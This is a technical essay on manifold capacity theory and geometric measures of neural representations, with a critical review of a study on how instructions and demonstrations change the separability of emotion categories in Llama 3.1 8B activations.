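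$$\varphi = 180^\circ - \psi + 2s ,$$

provided the two fans don't overlap.

A random vector t in the plane has an average squared length of 2 and is equally likely to point in any direction. With probability φ/360° it falls inside the wedge, where it is its own nearest point and contributes 2 on average. With probability one half it falls within 90° of the wedge on one side or the other. The nearest point is then on the edge, at a squared distance from the origin of $\|t\|^2\cos^2\theta$, where θ is the angle between t and that edge. Since $\cos^2\theta$ averages one half over this range, the contribution is 1. In the remaining directions the nearest point is the origin, which contributes nothing. Altogether,

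$$N^* = 2\cdot\frac{\varphi}{360^\circ} + 1\cdot\frac12 = \frac12 + \frac{\varphi}{180^\circ}.$$

| ψ | s | Labels | φ | N* | α = 2/N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0° | opposite | 90° | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 10° | opposite | 110° | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 120° | 10° | opposite | 80° | 0.94 | 2.12 |
| 120° | 10° | equal | 140° | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| 120° | 10° | average of both | | 1.11 | 1.80 |

Two perpendicular classes with no spread have a capacity of 2, the same as single points. A spread of 10° lowers the capacity to 1.8. If the centres then move apart to 120°, the capacity with opposite labels rises to 2.12. This can exceed the theoretical maximum because that maximum applies to an average over random labels.

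When both classes have the same label, neither is reflected and the wedge is ψ + 2s. Moving the centres apart now makes the task harder. Averaged over equal and opposite labels, the wedge is 90° + 2s whatever the value of ψ, which is why the last row of the table agrees with the second. (The average must be taken over N*. Averaging the two capacities would give 1.84.)

Whether measured capacity changes can therefore depend on the choice of dichotomies. Kirsanov and colleagues set one category against the rest, which with two classes always means opposite labels. Their method would show capacity rising as the class centres move from 90° to 120° apart, while averaging over random labels, as in the older theory, would show no change.

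### Why the two methods agree

The average over Gaussian vectors should equal the number of dimensions at which random projections start to keep the points separable. The two are linked because each weight vector in the projected space corresponds to one in the original space that lies in a random n-dimensional subspace. The projected points are separable exactly when this subspace contains a weight vector that solves the original dichotomy.

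The solutions also form a cone, W. If W were a flat subspace of d dimensions, a random n-dimensional subspace would share a line with it whenever n + d is greater than N. In three dimensions, for instance, two planes through the origin always share a line, but a random line through the origin almost never lies in a given plane.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved in *Living on the edge* that nearly the same rule holds for cones if we replace d with the cone's statistical dimension, δ(W). This is the average squared length of the projection of t onto W. For a flat subspace it equals the ordinary dimension, because each direction in an orthonormal basis of the subspace contributes 1 on average. A random subspace is unlikely to share a ray with W if n + δ(W) is well below N and likely to if it is well above, so the switch is around n = N − δ(W).

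The vector t is the sum of its projection onto V and a remainder whose negative is a solution. These two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to that of t, which is N on average. So δ(V) + δ(W) = N, and the switch happens around n = N − δ(W) = δ(V), the value in the cone formula.

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) used this theorem to bound the difference between the two estimates. The proof concerns readouts that predict a number within some tolerance, but it also applies to classification because it only requires the acceptable weights to generate a convex cone. The bound grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the difference approaches zero relative to that number as the dataset grows. For 500 points the bound is still loose. It guarantees only that the simulated N* is within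 about 100 dimensions of the formula's value, although both are 250 for unstructured points.

If we add random dimensions one at a time until the dichotomy becomes separable, we need exactly N* + 1/2 of them on average. This follows from the exact intersection formula behind the theorem. For example, in the plane with φ = 110°, a random line separates the classes with probability 1 − φ/180°, or about 39%, and otherwise we need both dimensions. The mean is therefore 1.61, which is 1/2 more than the N* of 1.11 from the cone formula.

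A difference of half a dimension is irrelevant when N* is 100, but the choice of estimate matters much more for very compact clouds, where N* is small. In the same example, defining N* as the smallest number of dimensions with at least an even chance of success gives an N* of 2 and a capacity of 1 instead of 1.8.

### Checks against simulation

Chou and colleagues compared their formula with the random-projection estimate on seven sets of neural recordings, on synthetic clouds and on artificial networks, and report that the capacities matched throughout. Two older formulas, which assume random labels and random or Gaussian arrangements of the manifolds, matched less well on the recordings. In one dataset, mice learned to judge whether clicks and flashes came at a high or a low rate. The formula's prediction of how many neurons were needed to separate the two categories correlated with the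 measured number at r = 0.99. Predictions that were all double the measured number would correlate just as strongly, so the match in the capacities themselves is stronger evidence.

They also ran the test in the other direction. Five emotions are too few for this, so they used an image network with 1,000 available categories. They kept the number of dimensions fixed at 2,048, added categories until half of the attempts at separation failed, and compared the number of categories at that point with the theory's prediction, αN.

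Small numbers of categories don't seem to be a problem here, although they were a weak point of the older theory. One of the neural datasets had only five categories of ten points each. Slatton and colleagues tested their related formula on five groups of five images in 25 dimensions. The formula gave a good approximation even though the success rate rose gradually rather than sharply. With five groups of 40 images in 200 dimensions, the formula was almost exact.

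None of these checks used activations from a language model, but the argument about cones doesn't depend on where the points come from, and anyone who doubts a particular result can run both methods on a few layers. Chun and colleagues compute N* directly with the cone formula. They point out that this involves no regularisation and no split into training and test data, two choices that affect a trained probe. It involves other choices, though, which make capacities hard to compare between studies.

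### Chance level and comparisons between studies

For five emotions with 100 sentences each, the chance level, which is the capacity of unstructured points, is about 0.02 (an N* near 250), so a reported capacity of 0.03 would be 50% above chance. The same capacity would be slightly below chance in the two public datasets on which Kirsanov and colleagues repeated their experiments. Their version of TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, has 65 questions in each of five categories and a chance level of 0.031. Their version of AG News has 63 news items in each of four categories and a chance level of 0.032.

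The cone formula also shows why capacity falls as we add sentences to each category. Each new activation adds a ray to the cone. If the cone doesn't already contain that ray, it grows, which raises N* and lowers capacity.

Cohen and colleagues divide capacity by the chance level, 2/M, which works well when a category's activations are spread out but overcorrects when they are compact. Suppose each emotion's activations nearly coincided, so that capacity was close to 2 for any number of sentences. After division, the same representation would score about 100 with 100 sentences per category and about 65 with 65. Drawing the same number of sentences from each dataset is safer. Chou and colleagues recommend equalising the number of points and the number of recorded units, and choosing both within a range where the conclusions don't depend on the exact values.

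Capacity depends directly on the number of categories, P. Suppose separating Fear from the other four emotions takes 100 dimensions. If each emotion counts as a category, the capacity is 5/100 = 0.05. If we merged the other four into a single category, "not Fear", the points, the labels and N* would stay the same, but P would be 2 and the capacity 0.02. Chun and colleagues' capacities are for two categories, with a chance level of 2/128, or about 0.016, so they can't be compared with capacities for five emotions without a correction.

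These problems largely disappear within a single experiment. If we change only the prompt or the layer and keep the same sentences, labels and dichotomies, M and P stay the same. Even then, the chance level may shift, because real activations differ from unstructured points in ways unrelated to the categories. We can measure the chance level by shuffling the labels among the sentences and computing capacity again.

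Chou and colleagues used this shuffled-label control in several datasets. In monkeys, the capacity of object categories rose from the pixels of the image to the visual area V4 and again to the inferotemporal cortex, but it did not rise with shuffled labels. In the example mouse from the learning experiment, capacity increased with the animal's accuracy over 22 sessions (r = 0.76), whereas capacity with shuffled labels decreased (r = −0.51). The chance level had changed as the animal learned, and a fixed value of 2/M would not have reflected this change.

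### Hyperplanes through the origin

Kirsanov and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both define capacity without an offset, so every hyperplane they consider passes through the origin. The capacity therefore depends on where the origin is. This matters for language models because their activations under one prompt probably share a large common component.

In the earlier example of two classes in a plane, with opposite labels and no spread, a large shared component puts both classes in almost the same direction from the origin. The angle ψ is then close to 0°, the wedge is close to 180°, and the capacity is about 1.33. Subtracting the mean of the two classes from both puts them on opposite sides of the origin. The wedge shrinks to a single ray and the capacity triples to 4, although the distance between the classes does not change.

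A common component is less of a problem with larger clouds. It can substitute for the missing offset, because a small weight along its direction adds nearly the same amount to w · x for every sentence. When the common component is much larger than the differences between sentences, N* is only about one dimension higher than with a true offset. That dimension accounts for most of N* in the plane, but it would be only about 1% of N* if N* were 100.

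Centring can even lower capacity when one category faces four others. If the centres of the five emotions are equally far from one another and their mean is at the origin, then along the direction of the Fear centre, Fear lies at 1 and each of the other centres at −1/4. Without an offset, a hyperplane perpendicular to this direction has to pass through 0, which is much closer to the other four clouds than to Fear. With an offset, it could move to 3/8, halfway between Fear and the other centres.

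For unstructured points we can calculate the size of this effect by extending Gardner's integral to labels split one to four. With the best offset b, the number of dimensions per point is

$$\frac{N^*}{MP} = \min_b\left[\tfrac15\left\langle (z+b)_+^2\right\rangle + \tfrac45\left\langle (z-b)_+^2\right\rangle\right] \approx 0.375 ,$$

where z is a standard normal number and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Without an offset, b is 0 and the result is the familiar 1/2. For 500 sentences, N* is therefore about 187 with an offset. Without one, it is about 188 if the activations have a large component in common and about 250 if they have none. The corresponding chance levels are 0.027, 0.027 and 0.020.

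Subtracting the mean of the 500 activations makes separation by chance harder still. For any weight vector w, the values of w · x then add up to zero, so the total for the 100 Fear sentences must cancel the total for the other 400. The centred activations span 499 dimensions, and the solutions have a statistical dimension of about 187, so N* is about 499 − 187 = 312, which lowers the chance level to 0.016.

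If the activations are not centred, a prompt that adds the same large vector to every activation could raise the capacity of unstructured points by up to a third, from 0.020 to 0.027, without changing the clouds or their relative positions. This effect could be detected with the shuffled-label control, because capacity would rise there too.

Allowing an offset in the quadratic program also makes capacity independent of the position of the origin. The weight vectors that separate the clouds with some offset still form a convex cone, so the theorem on random subspaces applies and the cone formula needs only one extra unknown. Slatton and colleagues mention a similar extension for their version. The calculation has to leave out the dichotomy that gives all categories the same label, because a large enough offset solves it with any weights.

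## Telling the shape of each category from the arrangement of all of them

Capacity can rise because each cloud becomes smaller or lower-dimensional, or because the clouds keep their shape but are positioned and oriented in ways that make them easier to separate. In the example of two classes in a plane with opposite labels, narrowing the classes raised capacity, and so did moving their centres apart.

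A prompt might make a language model's activations for all fearful sentences more alike, or it might leave their variety unchanged and move the whole Fear cloud away from Joy. Kirsanov and colleagues use this distinction to explain why prompts differ in capacity.

### Correlated spheres

*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) extended the older theory to manifolds with correlated centres and correlated directions of variation. Its general formula, which becomes simple for spheres, still averages the shortest correction to a random vector, but it stretches the measure of length to reflect the correlations.

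Take solid spheres of radius r in D dimensions, with centres at a distance $r_0$ from the origin. Any two centres have a cosine of $\rho_c$, and corresponding axes of any two spheres have a cosine of $\rho_a$. If the classifier needs no margin, then for a given D the capacity depends on these four numbers only through the ratio

$$\frac{r\,\sqrt{1-\rho_a}}{r_0\,\sqrt{1-\rho_c}} .$$

Each centre is the sum of a part that all the centres share and a part of its own, which has length $r_0\sqrt{1-\rho_c}$. A positive component of w along the shared part adds the same amount to w · x for every category, which helps the categories labelled +1 and hurts those labelled −1. This gives no net benefit when the labels are random, so only each centre's own part helps separate the categories.

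The axes split in the same way. If the weight vector w is perpendicular to the D shared directions, variation along them has no effect on w · x, leaving a sphere of radius $r\sqrt{1-\rho_a}$. This constraint removes D dimensions from the choice of w, which is negligible when there are many categories. Correlated centres therefore have the same effect as moving the spheres toward the origin, and so closer together, and correlated axes have the same effect as reducing their radii.

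For example, 19-dimensional balls with $r = r_0$ and no correlations have a capacity of 0.10. An axis correlation of 0.75 raises the capacity to about 0.22, as halving the radius would. A centre correlation of 0.75 lowers it to about 0.065, as doubling the radius would. With both correlations at 0.75, the capacity is 0.10 again. At the extremes, spheres with identical axes are as easy to separate as single points, and spheres with identical centres have zero capacity.

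Wakhloo and colleagues checked the ratio by simulation. They varied each of the four quantities in turn, holding the other three fixed, and the capacities all fell on the same curve. They also tested their general formula on an image network trained without labels. The formula estimated the measured capacity accurately, whereas the method of Cohen and colleagues, which removes the few directions that the centres share, greatly overestimated it in the later layers.

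The sphere result assumes random labels, an unlimited number of categories, equal correlations between all pairs, and no correlation between centres and axes. With only five emotions, the number of dimensions lost to the shared directions is no longer negligible. Suppose each cloud extends very far in 20 directions. If every cloud has its own 20, the weight vector has to be perpendicular to all 100, so N* is 102.5 and the capacity is 0.049. If all five share the same 20 directions, N* is 22.5 and the capacity is 0.22, which is much higher but still far below the 2 that the theory gives for many categories.

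*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which also uses GLUE, gives the opposite account of axis alignment. It argues that correlated variation makes random projections less diverse and so lowers capacity. The example of the five flat clouds and the result for spheres both contradict this, and Chou and colleagues found in simulations that capacity rises with axis correlation.

### Why the two contributions do not add up

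Since only the ratio matters, we can't uniquely divide a change in capacity into a part due to shape and a part due to arrangement. Suppose a prompt halves the radius of the 19-dimensional balls and also raises the axis correlation from 0 to 0.75. Each change halves the ratio, and together they raise the capacity from 0.10 to 0.50. If we change the radius first, the capacity goes from 0.10 to 0.22 and then to 0.50, so the radius appears to account for 0.12 of the increase and the correlation for 0.28. If we change the correlation first, the two figures swap.

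The rule that the later change gets the larger share also depends on the scale. On the scale of dimensions per category, which is the inverse of capacity, the value falls from 10 to 4.6 to 2.0, so the first change gets the larger share.

A cloud's size affects capacity only relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, because capacity does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. When the centres are correlated, the relevant distance is the part that the other centres do not share. Moving a cloud outward changes this ratio without changing the cloud itself, so a measure of size can explain capacity only if it includes some information about the cloud's position.

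### The effective measures of GLUE

Chou and colleagues derive their geometric measures from the capacity calculation. For each dichotomy and random vector t, the solver returns one anchor point per category. The average of a category's anchor points over all draws is its anchor centre, and the difference between each anchor point and this centre is the axis part.

Let S be the matrix with the P anchor points of one draw as its rows, $S_0$ the matrix of anchor centres and $S_1$ the matrix of axis parts, so that $S = S_0 + S_1$. Then compute three numbers for each draw:

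$$\begin{aligned}
a &= (St)^\top (SS^\top)^\dagger (St),\\
b &= (S_1t)^\top (S_1S_1^\top)^\dagger (S_1t),\\
c &= (S_1t)^\top (S_0S_0^\top + S_1S_1^\top)^\dagger (S_1t).
\end{aligned}$$

The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which also works for matrices without an ordinary inverse. The number a is the squared length of the projection of t onto the space that the anchor points span, and its average is N*. The number b is the same quantity for the axis parts alone. In c, the centres enter only through the matrix in the middle, where they reduce the effect of the variation around them. From the averages of the three numbers, Chou and colleagues define an effective dimension, an effective radius and a utility rate Ψ:

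$$D = \frac{\langle b\rangle}{P}, \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle b\rangle-\langle c\rangle}}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle a\rangle}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}{D}.$$

If five categories had averages of 100, 80 and 60 for a, b and c, the effective dimension would be 16, the effective radius 1.73 and the utility rate 0.6. The last formula would then give a capacity of 0.05, the same as dividing the number of categories by a (5/100).

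The formula for α is exact only because b and c cancel out and leave P/⟨a⟩, so it would hold for any other choice of b and c. The utility rate Ψ is a correction factor that turns the short formula for balls, $(1+R^{-2})/D$, into the true capacity. In the data that Chou and colleagues analysed, the short formula always overestimated capacity, so Ψ lay between 0 and 1. They regard the meaning of Ψ as an open question.

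Chou and colleagues describe arrangement with three further averages over pairs of different categories μ and ν. If $s_0^\mu$ and $s_1^\mu$ are the rows of $S_0$ and $S_1$ for category μ, centre alignment averages $s_0^\mu\cdot s_0^\nu$, axis alignment averages $s_1^\mu\cdot s_1^\nu$, and centre-axis alignment averages $s_0^\mu\cdot s_1^\nu$. The pseudocode also divides each product by the lengths of the two vectors, giving a cosine that doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Chou and colleagues offer the three averages as summary statistics, and none of them appears in the formula for capacity.

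The effective radius and dimension depend on how the categories are arranged as well as on the shape of each one, so the three alignments are not the only measures that reflect arrangement. Chou and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two clouds of 200 points in 1,000 dimensions. They varied the correlations between the clouds' centres and between their axes while holding each cloud's radius at 1 and its dimension at 4. Stronger centre correlation lowered capacity and raised the effective radius, while stronger axis correlation raised capacity and lowered the effective dimension. According to their explanation, correlated centres pull the anchor points toward the common centre of all the clouds, and correlated axes pull them toward the directions that the clouds share.

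The effective measures therefore describe the clouds in the arrangement the classifier has to separate, so they track capacity well but isolate shape poorly. The alignments are still useful for finding changes that have opposite effects on capacity. From V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, two visual areas of the monkey brain, effective radius and dimension fell and the centres became less aligned, all of which favours higher capacity. The axes also became less aligned, which lowers capacity, but capacity rose overall.

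### Manifold alignment analysis

Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, supplemented capacity with separate measures of orientation. They compared the covariance matrices A and B of two clouds, which record how much the activations vary in each direction. They first rescaled each matrix to the same total variance, so that a difference in size would not count, and then used a variant of the Bures distance, whose standard form is

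$$d^2(A,B) = \operatorname{tr}A + \operatorname{tr}B - 2\operatorname{tr}\!\left(A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

When each cloud is rescaled to a total variance of 1, the squared distance is 0 for clouds that vary in the same directions in the same proportions, and 2 for clouds that have no direction in common. Rescaling removes differences in size but not in shape, so two clouds with the same axes can still differ. If one has variances of 0.9 and 0.1 along two shared axes and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, the squared distance is 0.21.

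Their other measure, the signal mismatch distance, asks whether a numerical feature θ, such as the position of an object in a picture, changes the activations in the same way in both clouds. For each cloud, let $\bar{x}$ be the average of θ times the activation and C the average of the products $xx^\top$. With $C = C_A + C_B$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B)^\top C^{-1}(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B)}{\bar{x}_A^\top C^{-1}\bar{x}_A+\bar{x}_B^\top C^{-1}\bar{x}_B}.$$

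This measure is 0 if the feature has the same effect in both clouds and 2 if it has exactly opposite effects. To use it with sentences, we would need a numerical feature that varies within every emotion, such as sentence length.

Kuoch and colleagues compared three image networks trained with labels and seven trained without them, all with the same architecture. In the later layers, the networks trained without labels had larger, higher-dimensional clouds and a lower capacity. The correlation between centres was similar in both groups, but the clouds were better aligned in the networks trained without labels. This difference in alignment disappeared when the researchers assigned the images to clouds at random, so it depended on the actual categories.

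They cite the result for spheres and suggest that alignment helps these networks classify well despite their large clouds. This is plausible, but no formula for capacity uses the alignment distances, so the comparison does not show how much capacity the alignment added. The comparison also gives little information about the clouds' positions, because covariance matrices leave out the centres.

### The simpler set used for language models

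Kirsanov and colleagues chose not to use GLUE's effective radius and dimension because, with correlated clouds, these may not match the ordinary meaning of the words. They measured shape directly and averaged each result over the categories. For dimension they used the participation ratio of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a cloud's covariance matrix, each of which is the variance along one principal axis:

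$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or about 2.9. It would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were non-zero. The calculation requires subtracting the cloud's own mean first. Otherwise, the largest eigenvalue mainly reflects the cloud's distance from the origin, and the participation ratio of a distant cloud approaches 1 whatever its shape.

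They defined a cloud's radius as the largest distance between any two of its points. They described arrangement with axes alignment, the correlation between the axes of different clouds, and centre-axes alignment, the correlation between a cloud's axes and its own centre. They call these two measures together correlation structure.

The participation ratio is a good measure of dimension for small clouds. For the ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, it is 14.1, which is close to the effective dimension when the ellipsoid is small. As the ellipsoid grows, the effective dimension rises but the participation ratio stays at 14.1. A prompt could therefore change the number of directions that matter for separation without changing the participation ratio.

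The largest distance is a weaker choice because it depends on only two of the 100 points. Suppose all the points in a cloud lie at a distance of 1 from its centre, in perpendicular directions, so that any two are 1.41 apart. If one point moves out to a distance of 3, the largest distance rises to 3.16, while the root-mean-square distance from the centre rises by only about 4%. Outliers are a realistic concern in the emotion dataset because Kirsanov and colleagues converted a random 10% of the sentences to capitals and another 10% to lower case. If the capitalised sentences have unusual activations, the radius may largely measure the effect of capitalisation.

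The largest distance also depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ considerably between layers and may change with the prompt. Multiplying each sentence's activations by a separate positive factor leaves N* unchanged but can change the largest distance, the participation ratio and both alignments.

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), an earlier study of capacity in language models, divides each cloud's radius by the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre, so that overall scale does not affect the result. This helps less when all the centres share a large component. If a prompt adds the same long vector to every activation, the ratio becomes small for every cloud, although the clouds' sizes and the distances between them have not changed.

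The description of correlation structure also omits the correlation between the centres of different clouds. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) measures this as the average absolute cosine between pairs of centres. This correlation is one of only two that matter in the result for spheres. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) reports that it fell from layer to layer in deep image networks, and that this favoured higher capacity. In the networks that Kuoch and colleagues examined, it rose along with capacity while the clouds shrank. Without this measure, we cannot tell whether a language model follows either pattern.

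Kirsanov and colleagues measure centre-axes alignment by comparing a cloud's axes with its own centre, whereas the GLUE measure of nearly the same name compares them with the centres of other clouds. Spread along the direction of a cloud's own centre need not reduce capacity. If all of a category's activations lay on one ray from the origin, at widely different distances, the cloud would be long but would have the capacity of a single point.

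### Attribution by elimination

No formula combines the four measures into the capacity α, so nobody can calculate how much of a change in α they explain. When capacity differs between two prompts and the dimension and radius of the individual manifolds do not account for the difference, Kirsanov and colleagues attribute it to correlation structure. In one comparison, centre-axes alignment also followed the trend in capacity, which is stronger evidence for that explanation than ruling out dimension and radius alone.

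Elimination works only if the two shape measures capture everything about shape that matters. The mouse learning data that Chou and colleagues analysed suggest they may not. In the example mouse, the participation ratio barely correlated with accuracy (r = −0.16), whereas GLUE's effective dimension correlated very strongly (r = −0.91). Neither centre alignment (r = −0.31) nor axis alignment (r = −0.11) correlated significantly with accuracy, but someone relying on the participation ratio would have concluded that dimension played little part in learning and might have looked to the arrangement of the clouds for an explanation.

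This shows that a change the participation ratio doesn't explain isn't necessarily explained by alignment. It doesn't prove that the change was in the categories' shape, since the effective dimension also depends on their arrangement.

### Controls that would test an attribution

A direct test would change how the categories are arranged while keeping the shape of each one, then compute capacity again. This is easy to do with stored activations. Because the same 500 sentences appear under every prompt, we can also combine point clouds from different prompts.

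1. Rotate each cloud about its own centre, using a different random rotation for each category. The centres, the distances between points of the same cloud and the participation ratios stay the same, but the axes no longer line up with one another or with the centres.
2. Rotate each cloud about the origin, again with a different rotation for each category. This also preserves the distance of each centre from the origin and the angle between a cloud's axes and its own centre. It removes nearly all relations between clouds, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64.
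3. Move each cloud, without turning it, so that its centre is where the same category's centre lies under another prompt.

Suppose prompting with demonstrations gives a higher capacity than prompting with an instruction. If the difference is just as large after each cloud is rotated separately about the origin, the individual clouds are enough to explain it. If the difference disappears, the explanation must involve how the clouds lie relative to one another. Rotating each cloud about its own centre would then help show whether the orientation of the axes matters or only the position of the centres.

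We can measure four capacities by placing each prompt's clouds at their own centres and then at the other prompt's centres. If these were 0.10, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.50, as in the example of the 19-dimensional balls, changing either the clouds or the centres alone would roughly double capacity, and changing both would multiply it by five. We could average over the two orders of making these changes and attribute an increase of 0.20 to each, but that would be a convention.

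The rotations need the shuffled-label control too. Rotating each category's cloud separately about the origin destroys any component that all the activations share. With one category against four, such a component can raise the chance level by up to a third, so part of a fall in capacity after rotation could have nothing to do with emotions. The model also never produces the rotated activations, so the test concerns the geometry behind a capacity value, not how the model arrived at it.

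Kirsanov and colleagues report no control of this kind. Simulations by Chou and colleagues and by Wakhloo and colleagues varied the arrangement while keeping the shape fixed, but they used artificial clouds. Cohen and colleagues came closer with real activations. They replaced the clouds of an image network with balls and held the radius constant, which tests the role of shape. The random grouping that Kuoch and colleagues used is not such a control, because it changes the clouds' shapes and arrangement together.

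## Instructions and worked examples compared on one task

In Kirsanov and colleagues' main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B processed the same 500 test sentences after an instruction, after 1 to 40 demonstrations, and with no text before them. Demonstrations raised the manifold capacity of the five emotion categories in both the sentence embeddings and the last-token embeddings. The instruction raised it in the last-token embeddings but had little effect on the sentence embeddings. The researchers infer that the two kinds of prompt act at different points in the model's processing.

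### The sentences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the sentences ten at a time. Some requests fixed a topic and an intent and asked for two sentences per emotion. Others fixed the emotion and asked for two sentences per topic or two per intent. The topics were entertainment, politics, health, sports and technology, and the intents were idiomatic, metaphorical, literal, sarcastic and humorous. For variety, each request also specified a grammatical person and a tense, and required at least one sentence to meet a condition from a list of 18, such as resembling a headline or including a number.

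Mixing the labels this way makes it harder to predict one from another. If most fearful sentences were about health, activations that reflected only the topic would separate Fear from the other emotions fairly well. Each emotion, topic and intent has 100 sentences in each half of the dataset. With perfect mixing, each of the 125 combinations would have four sentences in the test half, but equal totals for each label don't guarantee this.

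Each label records the emotion that the request called for, and Kirsanov and colleagues report no check by human readers. One sarcastic sentence, about a favourite team that keeps fumbling the ball, is labelled Anger, though it could just as well express disappointment. Doubtful labels can lower capacity because a separating hyperplane must put every sentence on the correct side. They may lower it more under a good prompt than under a poor one, because the more clearly the activations reflect a sentence's real emotion, the deeper a mislabelled sentence lies in another emotion's cloud. Such errors would make the benefit of prompting look smaller than it is.

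Synthetic text may also be easier to sort than ordinary text. Claude may tend to express fear or surprise in certain ways, and because it wrote both the demonstrations and the test sentences, the demonstrations would expose Llama to those patterns. The researchers caution that their sentences may lack the complexity and variability of real language.

### The prompts

The three kinds of prompt differ only in what comes before the closing "Text:" and "Category:" lines.

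| Prompt | Text before the test sentence |
|---|---|
| Raw sentence | none |
| Instruction | "This is a text classification task. Possible categories are Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger, Surprise." |
| Demonstrations | "Text: [example sentence] Category: Joy", and so on for each example |

The researchers drew the example sentences at random from the half of the dataset not used for testing, but spread them as evenly as possible over the five emotions. With five examples, each emotion has one. With fewer, some emotions have no example and their labels don't appear in the prompt, whereas the instruction always lists all five.

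The prompts also differ in length. The instruction is about 20 tokens long. If each demonstration is about 25, then 40 of them put roughly a thousand tokens before the test sentence. A difference between the two prompts could come from the example sentences, their labels, the repeated format or simply the amount of preceding text. The experiments with altered labels help isolate the effect of the labels. Kirsanov and colleagues report no prompt with a thousand tokens of unrelated text, which would have tested the effect of length.

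The raw sentence is a natural baseline for the sentence embeddings but a less obvious one for the last token. Nothing in that prompt indicates that "Category:" refers to emotions, and "Health" would be a reasonable continuation for the sentence about a blood test. An increase over the raw sentence can therefore reflect information about which categories matter as well as better recognition of those categories.

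### Capacity in the sentence embeddings

The instruction and the demonstrations come before the test sentence, so both could have changed its activations. If the researchers had put the instruction after the sentence, the sentence embeddings would have been the same as for the raw sentence, and the researchers could not have used them to compare the effects of instructions and demonstrations.

Demonstrations raised capacity in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. The instruction produced no comparable change. In a further analysis that included the topic and intent tasks, Kirsanov and colleagues also found that when the prompt matched the categories, capacity in the middle layers rose with the number of examples, and the instruction had a much weaker effect.

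They attribute the rise to a lower dimension of the individual clouds and to an improved correlation structure. They do not say which of the two alignments improved, and they do not discuss the radius, although a smaller radius would also raise capacity. For emotions in the sentence embeddings, the evidence that the clouds changed shape is therefore a lower participation ratio, which measures the number of directions in which a cloud varies. This does not show whether the clouds also became more compact.

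The contrast may arise because Llama was trained to predict the next word, which it does at each token of the test sentence. Forty similar sentences help with this because they show that the text to follow is likely to be short, emotional and often humorous or sarcastic. A list of five category names helps much less. If this explanation is right, the labels in the demonstrations should matter little at this stage, and capacity in the sentence embeddings was in fact nearly the same when the researchers replaced the labels with letters or shuffled them. Example sentences without any labels should also raise capacity, but the experiment did not include such a prompt.

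The instruction's weak effect is harder to interpret than the demonstrations' strong effect, because averaging over tokens can hide a change. If an instruction changed the activations of only the last two tokens in a 20-token sentence, the sentence average would shift by only a tenth of the mean change in those two. The final token could still use the changed activations, since attention reads from individual tokens, not their average. A simple check would be to compute capacity from a single position, such as the last word of each sentence.

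A large change in the activations might also leave capacity almost unchanged. An instruction could shift every sentence's activation in the same direction, for example to mark the text as part of a classification task, without making the emotions much easier to separate.

### Capacity in the last-token embeddings

The instruction clearly raised capacity at the last token compared with the raw sentence, starting at about layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model, and lasting through the final layer. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to a reduction in dimension, together with changes in correlation structure. They again make no claim about the radius.

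A fall in dimension makes sense at the last token, because to answer correctly the model must give the same label to all 100 joyful sentences, even though they differ in topic, wording and tone. If the activations there retain less of that variety, the Joy cloud varies in fewer directions. But the participation ratio could also fall without the model discarding any variety, if variation along one or two directions grew while the rest stayed the same.

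Demonstrations raised capacity more than the instruction did, even with only a couple of examples, but the instruction gave better accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations. Adding examples lowered the dimension of the clouds. In the analysis that included topic and intent, matching demonstrations raised capacity from around layer 12 through the final layer.

A prompt with only two examples names at most two of the five emotions, but capacity is measured by separating each emotion from the other four. The rise therefore can't come simply from the model having seen every category. The examples might show the model that the task is about emotions, which would let it use what it learned about them in training. The example sentences and the repeated format may also help in ways unrelated to these particular labels.

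The researchers call several of these increases significant but report no statistical test, and the text gives no capacity values. They drew only three sets of examples for each number of demonstrations. The trend across different numbers of examples is somewhat reassuring, as is the finding that capacity hardly depended on which five examples the model received, even when accuracy did. They tested only one wording of the instruction, so they could not similarly measure how much its effect varies. Wording could matter. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, trained probes on activations under various combinations of prompt templates and found that prompting affected the quality of the representations.

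Chance level is another source of uncertainty, because a prompt may raise it by adding a common component to all the activations. This probably matters less here because the last token is the same for every sentence, so its activations are likely to have a large common component even without a prompt. Still, Kirsanov and colleagues do not report capacities for randomly regrouped sentences, which would have shown the chance level for each prompt.

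### Gemma 2, AG News and TREC

To check that the results did not depend on one model or on Claude's sentences, the researchers repeated the emotion experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and ran Llama on AG News and TREC. The AG News categories are Business, World, Sports and Sci/Tech. The TREC categories are Description, Entity, Human, Location and Numeric. They left out a sixth TREC category, Abbreviation, because it had too few questions to analyze.

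The paper's appendix plots accuracy for both models on all the tasks, but capacity and geometry for only some combinations.

| Model | Emotions | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | no | no |

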